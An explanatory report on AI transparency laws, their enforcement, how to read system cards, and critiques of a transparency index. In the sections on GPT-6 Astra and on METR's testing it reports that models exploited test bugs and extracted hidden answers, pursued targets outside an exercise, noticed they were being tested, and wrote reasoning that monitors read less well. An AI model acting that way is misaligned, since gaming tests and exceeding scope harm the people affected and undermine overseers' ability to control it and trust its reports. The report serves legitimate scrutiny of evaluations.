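The Commission can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $40 billion in turnover, the maximum would be $1.2 billion.

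### How a company may redact its documents

A large developer in California needs a legal ground to redact part of its account of a biological test from a transparency report. Section 22757.12 allows redactions necessary to protect the company's trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with another law. Hazardous test questions would qualify under public safety.

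In the published version, the company must describe what kind of material it removed and justify the removal, as far as it can without revealing what it is protecting. It could probably meet this requirement by writing "We removed the questions because they could help someone make a weapon", but not by blacking out text without explanation. It must also keep the unredacted text for five years.

The section does not require the company to file the full text with the state, and it gives no one a right to inspect it. The Attorney General can demand the text during an investigation, but must suspect wrongdoing first. If nobody asks for the text within five years, the company may destroy it, even if no outsider has checked whether the redaction was necessary.

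The act lets companies redact information for commercial reasons as freely as for safety reasons. A company can withhold a trade secret even when the public has a strong interest in knowing it, and does not have to show that disclosure would hurt anyone but itself. But because the company must justify each redaction, it should at least have to say whether it is protecting its business or the public. Readers can then ask whether rivals already have the information, or who could do harm with it.

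Companies can also avoid the redaction rules by leaving information out. SB 53 requires only summaries of risk assessments, and omitting a fact from a summary does not count as redacting it, so a report with no redactions may disclose less than one with several. The redaction rules do not require the company to mark the omission, explain it or keep a fuller version.

Under the EU Code, signatories give the AI Office their unredacted frameworks. They publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they may remove anything that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. Officials must keep the unpublished material confidential. Without opening an investigation, European regulators therefore receive more than California's do, but the European public may receive less than Californians.

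None of these rules expressly requires a company to tell the public a model's size, how often its safeguards fail, what share of its computing power goes to internal models or whether its board has delayed a release. A company may choose to include some of this in a summary.

### Enforcement so far

The first public allegation under SB 53 came about a month after the law took effect. OpenAI had classed its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex as "high" risk for cybersecurity under its safety framework, which called for special safeguards to stop such models from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reported that the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, claimed OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards.

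OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. It said the safeguards were necessary only when high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI believed the model lacked that ability. It admitted that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had clarified it in the model's system card. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, found the same documents unambiguous.

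If high cyber risk alone was enough to require the safeguards, the model's autonomy does not matter. If the model also had to be capable of long-range autonomy, the case depends on OpenAI's tests for it, which are open to doubt. OpenAI relied on proxy tests and the judgement of its own experts, and acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model led public benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

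Under SB 53, a company is not liable for a false statement about its compliance if the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. Section 22757.12 contains no such exception to the separate duty to comply with the framework. So OpenAI's reading could protect what it said about its compliance and still leave it liable for releasing the model without the safeguards.

The Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no finding has become public. In September 2026 the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) still said only that "some have claimed" a violation. Outsiders may be unable to tell whether a company has been cleared, warned or never investigated under SB 53.

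Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, called the alleged violation embarrassing because the law only requires a company to choose its own plan, describe it honestly and change it when necessary. Letting companies choose their own plans also gives them a reason to promise less. In May 2026 OpenAI published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to comply with SB 53 and the EU Code. Not For Private Gain calls it a weaker version of the framework in the Codex dispute, and notes that violating the new document is what exposes the company to SB 53's penalties. Anyone alleging a violation now has to check which document contains the broken promise.

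California's largest case against an AI developer relies mainly on older laws. On 16 November 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. He accused it of unfair competition, which in California includes misleading the public, and of creating a public nuisance. The state wants court orders, the surrender of any profits from the alleged misconduct, and $2,500 from each defendant for every proven violation, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026).

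The public learned from the lawsuit, rather than from a transparency report, how often OpenAI says it lost control of its AI agents during testing. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI told the office that this had happened more than 80 times. The figure comes from the company's own reports, and IBTimes UK cautions that these were not 80 confirmed cyberattacks.

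The complaint also shows the limits of a regulator's access. Bonta had opened a formal investigation, and the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) announced his demand for information about cybersecurity incidents and risks. He alleges that OpenAI responded with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, and refused to describe all the incidents it knew of. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reported that, according to his office, OpenAI had left detailed questions unanswered.

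OpenAI disputes this account. Its spokesperson Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press, in *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), that the company had published detailed technical and independent reports and would continue to share information with the Attorney General. He also said the suit singled out OpenAI over a problem that every major laboratory had found. No court has ruled on either claim. But a law that only requires a company to keep the full text of its documents gives weak protection if the company can respond to a subpoena with redacted copies.

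Four private organisations, including Public Citizen, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and two SpaceX companies in November under the same unfair-competition law. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) seeks court orders, not damages. If the case goes ahead, the organisations may be able to demand internal documents, though a court can keep them sealed.

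Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand information from developers of general-purpose AI models and fine them for incomplete or misleading answers. It does not have to announce its requests, and much of what it receives is confidential, so the lack of a public case is weak evidence that it has made no requests.

### Whether federal law should replace the state laws

The three state laws could be short-lived. In November 2025 President Trump called for a single federal standard to replace 50 state regimes, and a month later he signed an executive order with the same aim (Washington Legal Foundation, 2026). Only Congress can clearly override, or preempt, state laws. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which would suspend state laws on AI development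 for three years (Roll Call, 2026).

Supporters of preemption argue that differing state rules are expensive to follow. The three states' rules on frontier developers have much in common, which weakens the argument for now, but the incident deadlines already differ and more states could add their own. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the June draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier safety, but thought its preemption was so broad that the bill would do more harm than good as written. Obernolte and Trahan later introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would let the government halt the release of dangerous models.

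In June, Anthropic wrote that "absent a strong federal law, states should retain full authority to legislate". On 16 October it confirmed that it was circulating its own draft federal bill, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*. Politico had obtained the draft and published the story that day.

The draft would override state and local rules on public risk disclosures, outside audits and reports of critical incidents. According to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill*, which relays Politico's report, federal law would instead require developers to publish transparency reports for new models, adopt safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report critical incidents to the Commerce Department. Evaluators registered with the department would assess developers periodically and would have 72 hours to report an imminent catastrophic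 risk.

The public would not necessarily lose information under this exchange, and people outside the three states would gain a legal guarantee of disclosure. But state officials would lose the power to enforce or strengthen the rules that the draft replaces, and Illinois's audits might never begin.

Most critics concentrated on the government's power to stop a model. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington that a catastrophe was imminent to do so. Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, objected that a stop order would expire after 45 days and the government would then have to prove its whole case again. He also found a clause that seemed meant to end states' power to halt a dangerous model, although a drafting gap made it ineffective. He proposed letting state attorneys general apply to the same court, so that public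 safety would not depend on one federal official.

In *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz judged the draft stronger than the FRONTIER Act on transparency but weaker on enforcement. He thought Anthropic was trading away important state laws for too little. He also quoted Bullock, who considered it a "pretty reasonable" bill with better rules on auditors' access to information, but wanted a new proposal to go further than FRONTIER. Bullock thought a possible reason for the draft's weak stopping power was that a president hostile to a particular company could abuse a stronger one. This worry was plausible, since the Trump administration had banned Anthropic from the Pentagon in February and forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June.

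*Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, by thezvi, reproduces the company's answer, written by its head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, and objects to it. Cimino wrote that preemption should be narrow and that Congress should override state safety laws only with a very strong federal standard. The draft bill left states free to protect children and whistleblowers and preserved their common law on liability. Cimino promised to make clearer that states could also set standards for independent evaluators and regulate a laboratory's ability to shut down a model.

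These revisions would not restore the state disclosure laws. Cimino specifically defended common federal standards for "public disclosure of testing and incident reporting", the main subjects of SB 53 and the RAISE Act. Wiblin noted that the revisions also would not let states halt a model themselves. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, conceded that the company could have handled the matter better, but attributed the problem to communication.

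Anthropic's draft competes with the FRONTIER Act in the House. In the Senate, John Thune, Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz have drafted a competing bill on catastrophic AI risks, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*. On 30 November the leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI separately repeated their calls for tighter guardrails, Grande (2026) reported. Judging a federal bill's effect on disclosure requires comparing it with the state duties it would replace, including who could enforce them and whether a state could add to them later.

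| Law | Who is covered | What the public receives | What goes only to an authority or auditor | Incident deadline | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | Developers above 10²⁶ operations; most duties only above $500 million in revenue | Safety framework; transparency report by release, with risk summaries from large developers | Incident reports; summaries of risks from internal use, normally every three months | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | $1 million per violation |
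| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Same thresholds as California | Safety framework and transparency reports | Incident reports | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Illinois, SB 315 (audits from 2028) | Frontier developers | Information about safety frameworks | Evidence for the annual independent audit | Incident reporting required | Set by state law |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice (fines since August 2026) | General-purpose models; stricter duties presumed above 10²⁵ operations | Summary of training content; summaries of frameworks and risk reports where necessary | Technical documentation on request; signatories' full frameworks and risk reports; incident reports | 2 to 15 days under the Code, depending on the harm | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

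## Reading a system card or risk report

The transparency reports that California now requires grew out of the "model card", a much shorter document proposed in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019) by Margaret Mitchell and colleagues, most of them then at Google. Developers would attach a card to each trained model, stating what the model was for, how they had tested it and how its accuracy varied between groups, such as men and women or people with lighter and darker skin. One of the paper's examples was a card for a program that detects smiles in photographs. A buyer could use the card to decide whether the program suited the job.

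System cards in 2026 cover far more, because a general-purpose model can do harm in many more ways than a smile detector can. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is as long as a short book. It first covers harmful requests, jailbreaks, medical advice, factual errors, whether the model respects restrictions, and whether people can monitor the model, then the dangerous capabilities named in OpenAI's safety framework. It also includes findings from outside evaluators, and a log at the top lists changes since publication.

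A risk report is a developer's longer argument about how dangerous its models are and why its safeguards are sufficient, and it can be published separately from a model release. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, supports its conclusion about misalignment (models acting against their developer's intentions) with eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. The report also lists ways the argument could fail, for example if models recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. Reading a system card is mostly a matter of checking tests, but readers of a risk report also have to work out which claims its conclusion depends on.

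### What to check, and in what order

A reader should first establish which version of the model each result describes. Developers have good reasons to test early versions, versions with less safety training, and finished versions with the surrounding safeguards switched off, but customers use none of these. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers two forms of one model with different levels of safeguards. Fable, the form for general use, blocks certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity, so a result for one form may not apply to the other.

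The reader can next check three dates: when staff began using the model, when customers could use it, and when the card appeared. In the two lapses of 2025, customers could use a model that had no published card. Google, which published its card for Gemini 2.5 Pro about three weeks after releasing the model, told TechCrunch that the release was experimental and that a card would follow when the model became generally available. OpenAI told TechCrunch that GPT-4.1 needed no card because it was not a frontier model.

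Both explanations depend on labels the companies gave their own products. People could use the "experimental" Gemini for real tasks. OpenAI's reason is somewhat better, since a model weaker than one it has already documented probably adds little danger. But outsiders would have needed test results to know that GPT-4.1 was weaker in the ways that matter.

In September 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each published the card for their new flagship model on the day of release. OpenAI covered two further models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, in an appendix added on 22 September to the card for its flagship, Astra, so someone looking for a card under either name could miss it. A card published on release day can still come after the company has started using the model internally. Astra's card describes the safeguards OpenAI introduced for its own staff's use of the model, but the section on internal deployment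 gives no start date for that use.

A dated copy is useful because companies edit these documents. Six days after publishing Astra's card, OpenAI added cautions to the alignment section and removed a chart comparing models. It later corrected Astra's scores on a medical test that it had configured wrongly. According to the change log in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, the company changed its description of an earlier promise from covering "all future models" above a certain capability to covering "all future frontier models". Anthropic said the second wording matched the original promise, which a reader can check against the older card. Both companies logged their changes, which makes such checks possible.

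The reader then needs to know how hard the testers tried to bring out the capability, a process researchers call elicitation. In one test reported in Astra's card, OpenAI gave the model 60 multiple-choice questions about the practical knowledge involved in creating biological threats and used the experts' consensus score, 80%, as its warning line. Astra scored 63%, partly because it refused to answer many of the questions. When OpenAI counted refusals as correct answers, the score rose to 90%. That is probably too high, since the model might have got some of those questions wrong, but it is the safer figure to use for ruling out a danger. OpenAI describes its capability results as a lower bound, because better prompting, further training or longer attempts might reveal more.

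The reader should then check whether the company set the threshold before it saw the results, by comparing the wording in the report with the safety framework that was in force before testing. The choice of tests matters even if the threshold stays the same. OpenAI used to run three tests of whether a model could help experts design new biological agents. For Astra it retired two and added three, and the model stayed below the Critical threshold on all four tests in the new set. OpenAI says the new tests are more relevant to the threat, and it reported results on the retired ones a final time. If a company dropped old tests without reporting them, readers couldn't tell whether a change in results came from the model or from the new tests.

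Many conclusions that look like measurements rest on judgement. Developers used to rule out dangerous autonomy by showing that a model failed certain tasks, but recent models pass them. According to the commentator thezvi in *Claude Opus 4.6*, Anthropic relied on a survey of its own employees to conclude that Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating research. Anthropic was itself uneasy about this kind of evidence, and explained in its *Sabotage Risk Report* on the model that it had promised such reports so that compliance would not depend on "difficult and subjective" assessments of capability. The problem remained in July, when thezvi complained in *Claude Opus 5* that Anthropic's autonomy tests were "fully saturated", meaning that the models scored too high for the tests to distinguish between them.

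Outside evaluators have the same difficulty. METR (2026) tried to measure the length of software tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, could complete. The model exploited bugs in the test environment more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same set-up. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. The result depended heavily on how METR detected and counted such cheating, so even an estimate in hours would have involved a lot of judgement. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, gave METR's general view that abilities relevant to AI research are also becoming harder to measure.

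A judgement can still be sound, because someone who has spent a month watching a model fail at research may know more than a test could show. But the card should identify who made the judgement, what they had seen and whether anyone disagreed.

Omissions are harder to notice than redactions. The *Sabotage Risk Report* says that Anthropic removed some text from the public version, and the August risk report has a section on what the company redacts. Astra's card has three paragraphs on data and training with no visible redactions, but they don't name any datasets or say how much data or computing power OpenAI used. They disclose little more about how OpenAI built the model than the GPT-4 report disclosed about GPT-4 in 2023.

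Finally, the reader should compare what outside evaluators tested with what the company concluded. An evaluator's name in a card shows only that the evaluator did some work, so the reader should also look for the question it tried to answer, the access it had, and who could change what it wrote.

### Claude Opus 5.5

Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, the day it released the model. Its announcement, *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), emphasised that the model had the best scores to date on Anthropic's automated audit of behaviour. The card's executive summary includes less favourable results. When Anthropic tested Opus 5.5 as an agent without the safeguards it applies in production, the model refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of any model in the comparison. It also did worse than Opus 5 in long conversations about surveillance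 and influence operations. The two accounts are consistent because they describe different tests, but anyone who read only the announcement's opening would have a more favourable impression of the model.

Anthropic treats Opus 5.5 as able to help with known chemical and biological weapons (its CB-1 threshold) but not with novel ones (CB-2). An outsider can accept the first conclusion fairly easily, because if it is wrong, Anthropic has applied safeguards it did not need. A mistake about CB-2 would be much more serious.

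Anthropic based its CB-2 conclusion on a comparison with Mythos 5.1. It found that Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and still had several of the weaknesses it had considered disqualifying in the earlier model. Anthropic adds that these weaknesses limit the model's ability "to substitute for scarce human expertise". Some of the evidence is therefore in the Mythos 5.1 card, and a reader who wants to judge the conclusion has to read both cards.

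That phrase comes from a recent change to the threshold. thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.8* explains that Anthropic used to ask whether a model could significantly help people trying to make novel weapons. It now asks whether the model can functionally replace scarce, world-leading specialists, which is a harder test to meet. Anthropic called the change a revision in its policy but a clarification in the Opus 4.8 system card. The August risk report lists updates to both the novel-weapons threshold and the threshold for automating AI research. The new definition may be better, but "not reached" in September does not mean the same thing as it did under the old wording.

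On research, Anthropic concludes that Opus 5.5 is far from replacing its scientists and engineers, and that its internal measures show no sustained doubling in the pace of development due to AI. Outsiders cannot see those measures, but they can compare the conclusion with figures Anthropic published five days earlier in a post on measuring the pace of AI development. According to the post, Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February.

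No law required Anthropic to publish this, and the figures give outsiders a rare view of what happens inside a developer. But Anthropic acknowledged that it used its own models to rate the work. If Claude tends to overrate work by Claude, the share is too high. If that tendency changed between February and August, the change could account for some of the rise. Readers can't infer the direction of any error from the company's motives either, because a high figure may impress investors but alarm regulators. An outside evaluator could make the figure much more useful by grading a random sample of the same tasks by hand.

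Claude could lead 26% of the work without doubling the pace of progress, because progress may still be limited by computing power or by the parts that people do. The 26% figure therefore shouldn't be read as a measure of speed.

Anthropic also writes that external testing "produced findings consistent with this determination". METR (2026) published its contribution on its own site, so readers can check this claim. METR had access to Opus 5.5 for ten business days and tested it on five tasks, including a constrained competition to train a small language model quickly. It asked whether the model would dramatically accelerate research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so during the development of Opus 5.5. METR stated that it was not trying to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies and did not assess the model's alignment. Anthropic could review and edit the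 text before METR approved it. METR's findings therefore support a claim close to Anthropic's, but nobody outside the company confirmed that Opus 5.5 was below Anthropic's own threshold.

METR's work gives no support to the rating for misalignment. Anthropic writes that its assessment "remains" that the risk of catastrophic harm is low, and refers to the August report for the argument. In July, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 had described the alignment risk of Fable 5 as "very low". Anthropic disclosed the change in the card for Fable 5.1, but a reader who opened only the Opus 5.5 card would not learn from the word "remains" that the company had recently become more worried. The August report came out before Opus 5.5, so the reader also has to find out how far its argument covers this model.

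So an outsider can verify the dates, the changes in the thresholds, the decline in the safety rating and the limits of METR's work. Customers can test the released model with its safeguards on. Outsiders have to trust Anthropic on the internal measures of research pace, the judgement that certain weaknesses rule out CB-2 and the evidence from monitoring its own use of its models.

### GPT-6 Astra

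OpenAI gave the public some warning about Astra before it published a system card. On 7 August it wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities, the highest level in its safety framework. It had reached this conclusion the night before, based on internal tests and expert assessments. A later update promised more detail in the card at launch. On 3 September the card confirmed that Astra had reached the Critical level. Given suitable tools and access, Astra can discover new flaws in many hardened systems and work out how to attack through them, and it does not need step-by-step human direction.

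OpenAI's finding that Astra is above the threshold is easier to believe than a reassuring finding would be, because a company has less reason to invent a result that obliges it to restrict its product. But the finding also advertises the model's power, which gives OpenAI some reason to exaggerate. Ordinary customers can't repeat the decisive tests because OpenAI limited the most advanced cyber capabilities to a small group of testers, so they have to trust OpenAI and those testers about how far above the threshold Astra is.

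The card's account of alignment shows why outside tests matter. In the opening summary, also published separately as *Safety overview* (2026), OpenAI says Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. One of OpenAI's tests gave the models extremely hard hacking problems, with a forbidden shortcut within reach. At the highest reasoning setting, Sol tried to exploit the shortcut in 55% of attempts and Astra never did.

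Much further on, the card reports results from a simulation built by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. The institute gave Astra difficult security challenges in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra went after targets outside the exercise, for example by trying to get malicious code accepted into other people's software. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, this fell to 2 in 500. No real system was at risk, and Astra often considered that the setting might be fake, so the institute was unsure how much the result revealed about real behaviour. Still, the institute found a rate of 12% where OpenAI's own test had found zero, for the same model and broadly the same fault. OpenAI had cautioned that its result came from two planted services and did not establish how Astra would behave elsewhere.

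Apollo Research, an evaluator that studies deception by AI systems, had three days to test a near-final version of Astra. At the highest setting, Astra expressed awareness that it was being tested in about half the samples. Apollo found little misbehaviour, but concluded that low rates under those conditions were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment in either direction.

The most important admission concerns OpenAI's use of other models to read Astra's written reasoning for signs of trouble. OpenAI found that this reasoning reveals less about misbehaviour than Sol's did, and that Astra has more control over what it writes. Most of the worrying results came from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade its monitors. Monitors that could also see the model's actions did much better in many of the tests, and OpenAI expects them to catch highly destructive acts. But the company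 concluded that if Astra secretly tried to do badly on a test, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably".

This weakens other parts of the card, because any conclusion that Astra lacks a dangerous ability depends on the model having tried. OpenAI also compared Astra and Sol on 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff, with another model simulating the computer's responses. Its monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol, a fall of 53%. But OpenAI identified misbehaviour by judging the models' written reasoning, so some of the fall could come from Astra writing less about its misbehaviour rather than misbehaving less. In its revision of 9 September, OpenAI told readers to interpret the alignment results alongside the limits of monitoring. That is the right advice, but it came after the launch coverage.

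Outsiders can check the card's arithmetic, track its revisions and compare OpenAI's tests with those of the outside evaluators. They cannot rerun the comparison on staff tasks because it uses private data. They also cannot easily test how much the model's reasoning reveals, because that requires the original text and users see only summaries. Even the UK institute found that up to 80% of the summaries were missing in its longest simulated cyber exercises, and it ran out of time to test how well monitoring works when Astra acts as an agent.

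OpenAI released Astra despite the decline in monitoring because its alignment tests showed that the model was more likely than Sol to respect restrictions. It also promised not to accept further decline "beyond a limit" without new ways to demonstrate alignment. The passage gives no figure for the limit, so readers of the next card will not be able to tell from the promise alone whether OpenAI has kept it.

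## Using transparency scores to compare companies

Few people have time to read a dozen companies' system cards closely, so several groups publish transparency scores. The best known is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, compiled mainly by researchers at Stanford. (A foundation model is a large general-purpose model that people can adapt to many tasks.) The researchers score each company out of 100 on what it discloses about its main model and its practices. Their most quoted result, a fall in the average score from 58 to about 40, greatly exaggerates the decline in what companies disclosed.

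### How the index works

Each of the 100 indicators is a yes-or-no question, such as whether a company discloses the computing power it used for a model's final training run. A company's score is its number of yes answers. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) sorts the questions into three groups. The 34 "upstream" questions concern the data, labour, computing power and money that went into the model. Another 30 concern the model itself, including its abilities, risks, safeguards and release. The 36 "downstream" questions concern who uses the model, what the company forbids and how it handles incidents.

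For the 2025 edition, the researchers asked 23 companies to submit a report answering every question, and seven agreed. The researchers wrote reports on six others, including Anthropic and xAI, using public sources such as system cards. An AI agent built on Anthropic's Claude searched the same sources. For a typical company, it found material the researchers had missed on 13 indicators and missed material they had found on eight. The researchers checked the agent's findings, but these differences suggest that a company can fail to earn a point because nobody found the relevant page.

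Two researchers scored every answer independently and agreed 89.4% of the time. They settled the rest by discussion, then sent each company its draft scores. Companies had a week to reply, and many then exchanged emails and met with the team. On average, companies corrected or added to about 19 answers and gained almost ten points. Google finished only six points ahead of OpenAI, so the effort a company puts into its reply can change its rank.

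A company can earn a point without revealing the requested information. If only its cloud supplier knows how much energy the training used, the company can earn the point by saying so and naming the supplier. The researchers also generally give the point if a contract forbids disclosure and the company makes that clear.

### Results from 2023 to 2025

The first edition, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), scored ten companies using information they had already published. Scores averaged 37 and ranged from 12 for Amazon to 54 for Meta.

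In May 2024 the researchers asked the same questions but required companies to submit reports. Fourteen did, and the average score rose to 58, and the highest was 85. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) took this as evidence that the index helps to make companies more open. That claim has some support, because companies published new information on an average of 16.6 indicators. Some of it was modest, such as confirmation that a company had used no human labour to create training data.

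The December 2025 edition scored 13 companies, which averaged 40.69. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, followed by Writer (72) and AI21 Labs (66). All three sell mainly to businesses. Anthropic scored 46, Google 41, Amazon 39 and OpenAI 35. xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney came last with 14 each. Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba all published model weights but scored between 26 and 32, so publishing weights did not guarantee a good score.

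Companies disclosed least about their training data. They earned 15% of the available points on questions about its size, languages and subject matter, and about outside access to it. The scores were 25% for how much people use their models and for what, and 26% for computing power. Ten of the 13 companies gave none of the key facts about the environmental impact of training. Only IBM and Writer disclosed what their models had cost to build (IBM estimated $10 million for one of its Granite models). No company adequately disclosed how much its test questions overlapped with its training data, so readers cannot tell how much of any published test score comes from memorized answers.

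Every company earned the points for publishing its terms of use and a log of changes to the model. Wan and colleagues observe that companies tend to disclose what the law requires or what helps them sell. They suggest that copyright lawsuits discourage openness about data.

The reports also record some companies' reasons for withholding information. For 27 indicators, Anthropic's entry says that the information is proprietary and that withholding it protects the company's competitive advantage, which is at least candid about the commercial motive. Google cites both trade secrets and security for withholding its computing figures, saying that "bad actors" might combine the numbers with other details to reverse-engineer its approach. The security argument would be more convincing if Google explained what those actors could then do.

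### How much of the fall remains in a fair comparison

Between the 2024 and 2025 editions, the researchers changed the questions, made some stricter, and scored a different set of companies. The effect of scoring different companies is easy to calculate from the published scores.

| Companies | Edition | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| All 14 | 2024 | 58 |
| The nine scored in both editions | 2024 | About 55 |
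| The same nine | 2025 | 49 |
| All 13 | 2025 | 41 |

The nine companies scored both times lost an average of five to six points. This is a range because the published comparison gives AI21 Labs' loss only as fewer than ten points. The other two-thirds of the 17-point fall in the overall average came from changes in which companies were scored. The five that left the index had averaged about 63 in 2024, while the four that joined, DeepSeek, Alibaba, xAI and Midjourney, averaged 21.5.

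Even among the nine companies, the changes in score varied widely. Mistral lost 37 points, Meta 29 and OpenAI 14. Amazon, Anthropic, Google and AI21 Labs each lost fewer than ten, while IBM gained 31 and Writer 16.

Some of the remaining fall in scores comes from how the researchers gathered evidence. Mistral and Anthropic wrote their own reports in 2024 but not in 2025, and companies whose reports are written by the researchers score about half as much as those that write their own. Without these two, the average fall is only one or two points. Excluding them may understate the fall, since a company that declines to write a report may also have become more secretive. Wan and colleagues checked this by comparing the two groups on six indicators that depend on material anyone can find, such as published weights. Companies that wrote reports averaged 4.6 points out of six, and the others 3.5.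 Companies that don't write reports do seem to be less open, but by much less than the total scores suggest.

The questions had changed too. Only nine of the 100 stayed the same, while 36 were adapted from old ones and 55 were new. Under the old rules, a company could earn a point for saying its model could do "text generation". In 2025 it had to list the abilities it had specifically trained the model to have. A company that published the same information in both years could therefore have lost points.

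The cleanest comparison would use the nine unchanged questions and the nine companies scored in both years. The paper gives no total for this, but it gives examples of companies that withheld information they had previously disclosed. AI21 Labs disclosed the size of its training data in 2024 (1.2 trillion tokens) but not in 2025. Meta stopped saying how many chips it had used for training, though it still named the type. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its supplier of computing power in 2024 but named no supplier in 2025. Microsoft's investment in OpenAI was public knowledge, so keeping the information from rivals seems an unlikely reason for the omission.

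Some companies, most clearly Meta, did become less open, but the index does not show that the typical company's transparency fell by 17 points. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025) separately found that developers' own reporting on environmental impact and bias had become sparser over time. It also found, through interviews, that developers often treated disclosure as a low priority unless it helped to sell a product or satisfied a regulation.

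Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) also states that transparency declined in 2025, but it repeats the transparency index's December result, so the two are not separate evidence of a decline. HAI, Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, houses the centre that produces the transparency index.

Wan and colleagues acknowledge most of these problems, including that changes in the questions, companies, reporting methods and models may all have contributed to the fall. They also made the nine-company comparison themselves. They still see a wider decline in transparency, partly because fewer companies cooperated. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 30% of the companies contacted agreed to submit reports, down from 74% a year earlier. The team had announced in 2023 that it would revise the questions as the field changed. The revision was reasonable,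 since a point for "text generation" was uninformative, but it made the yearly averages a poor measure of change.

### What the total leaves out

A point shows that a company disclosed something, but the disclosure may be false. The researchers check whether an answer is specific enough. They have no access to the company's records, so an invented figure could earn the same point as an accurate one.

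The total also gives every question equal weight. A company earns one point for publishing a risk evaluation by the time it releases a model, and one for disclosing how much water it used in training. IBM's answer on risk evaluation listed scores for subjects such as explicit content, deception and violence. Those are real risks, but readers can learn little from those scores about whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. IBM's total of 95 is a good score for openness, but it isn't evidence that IBM has studied the gravest dangers more carefully than Anthropic, which scored 46.

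Each company's score is also based on a single flagship model as of May 2025, chosen by either the company or the researchers. The model was o3 for OpenAI and Claude 4 for Anthropic, so the scores predate GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. Scoring one model can also miss lapses involving a company's other models from the same period. OpenAI earned the point for publishing a risk evaluation on time because it had done so for o3, and the missing system card for GPT-4.1 did not count against it.

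Two companies with similar totals may disclose different things. Google and Amazon finished two points apart, but Google earned ten points that Amazon did not, and Amazon earned eight that Google did not. Anthropic beat OpenAI by 11 points, but the two scored the same on risks (three out of five) and on safeguards built into the model (four out of five). Anthropic's lead came from other subjects, including how people use its models. For someone who wants to know which company discloses more about dangerous capabilities, comparing the answers on that subject is more useful than comparing totals.

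The researchers disclose several ties to the companies they score. Kevin Klyman, one of the lead authors, took a job at Google in October 2025. According to the paper, the team had already decided the scores by then, he took no further part in the project, and a colleague reviewed his contributions. Percy Liang co-founded Together AI and consulted for Microsoft until 2023. Rishi Bommasani helped write the EU's Code of Practice, whose signatories the paper compares with other companies. The Stanford bodies behind the index have partnerships with Google and with IBM, the top scorer. The paper states that these relationships did not affect the results. The team publishes each company's answers, so readers can partly test this claim by checking whether IBM's answers deserved their points.

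### Two other scorecards

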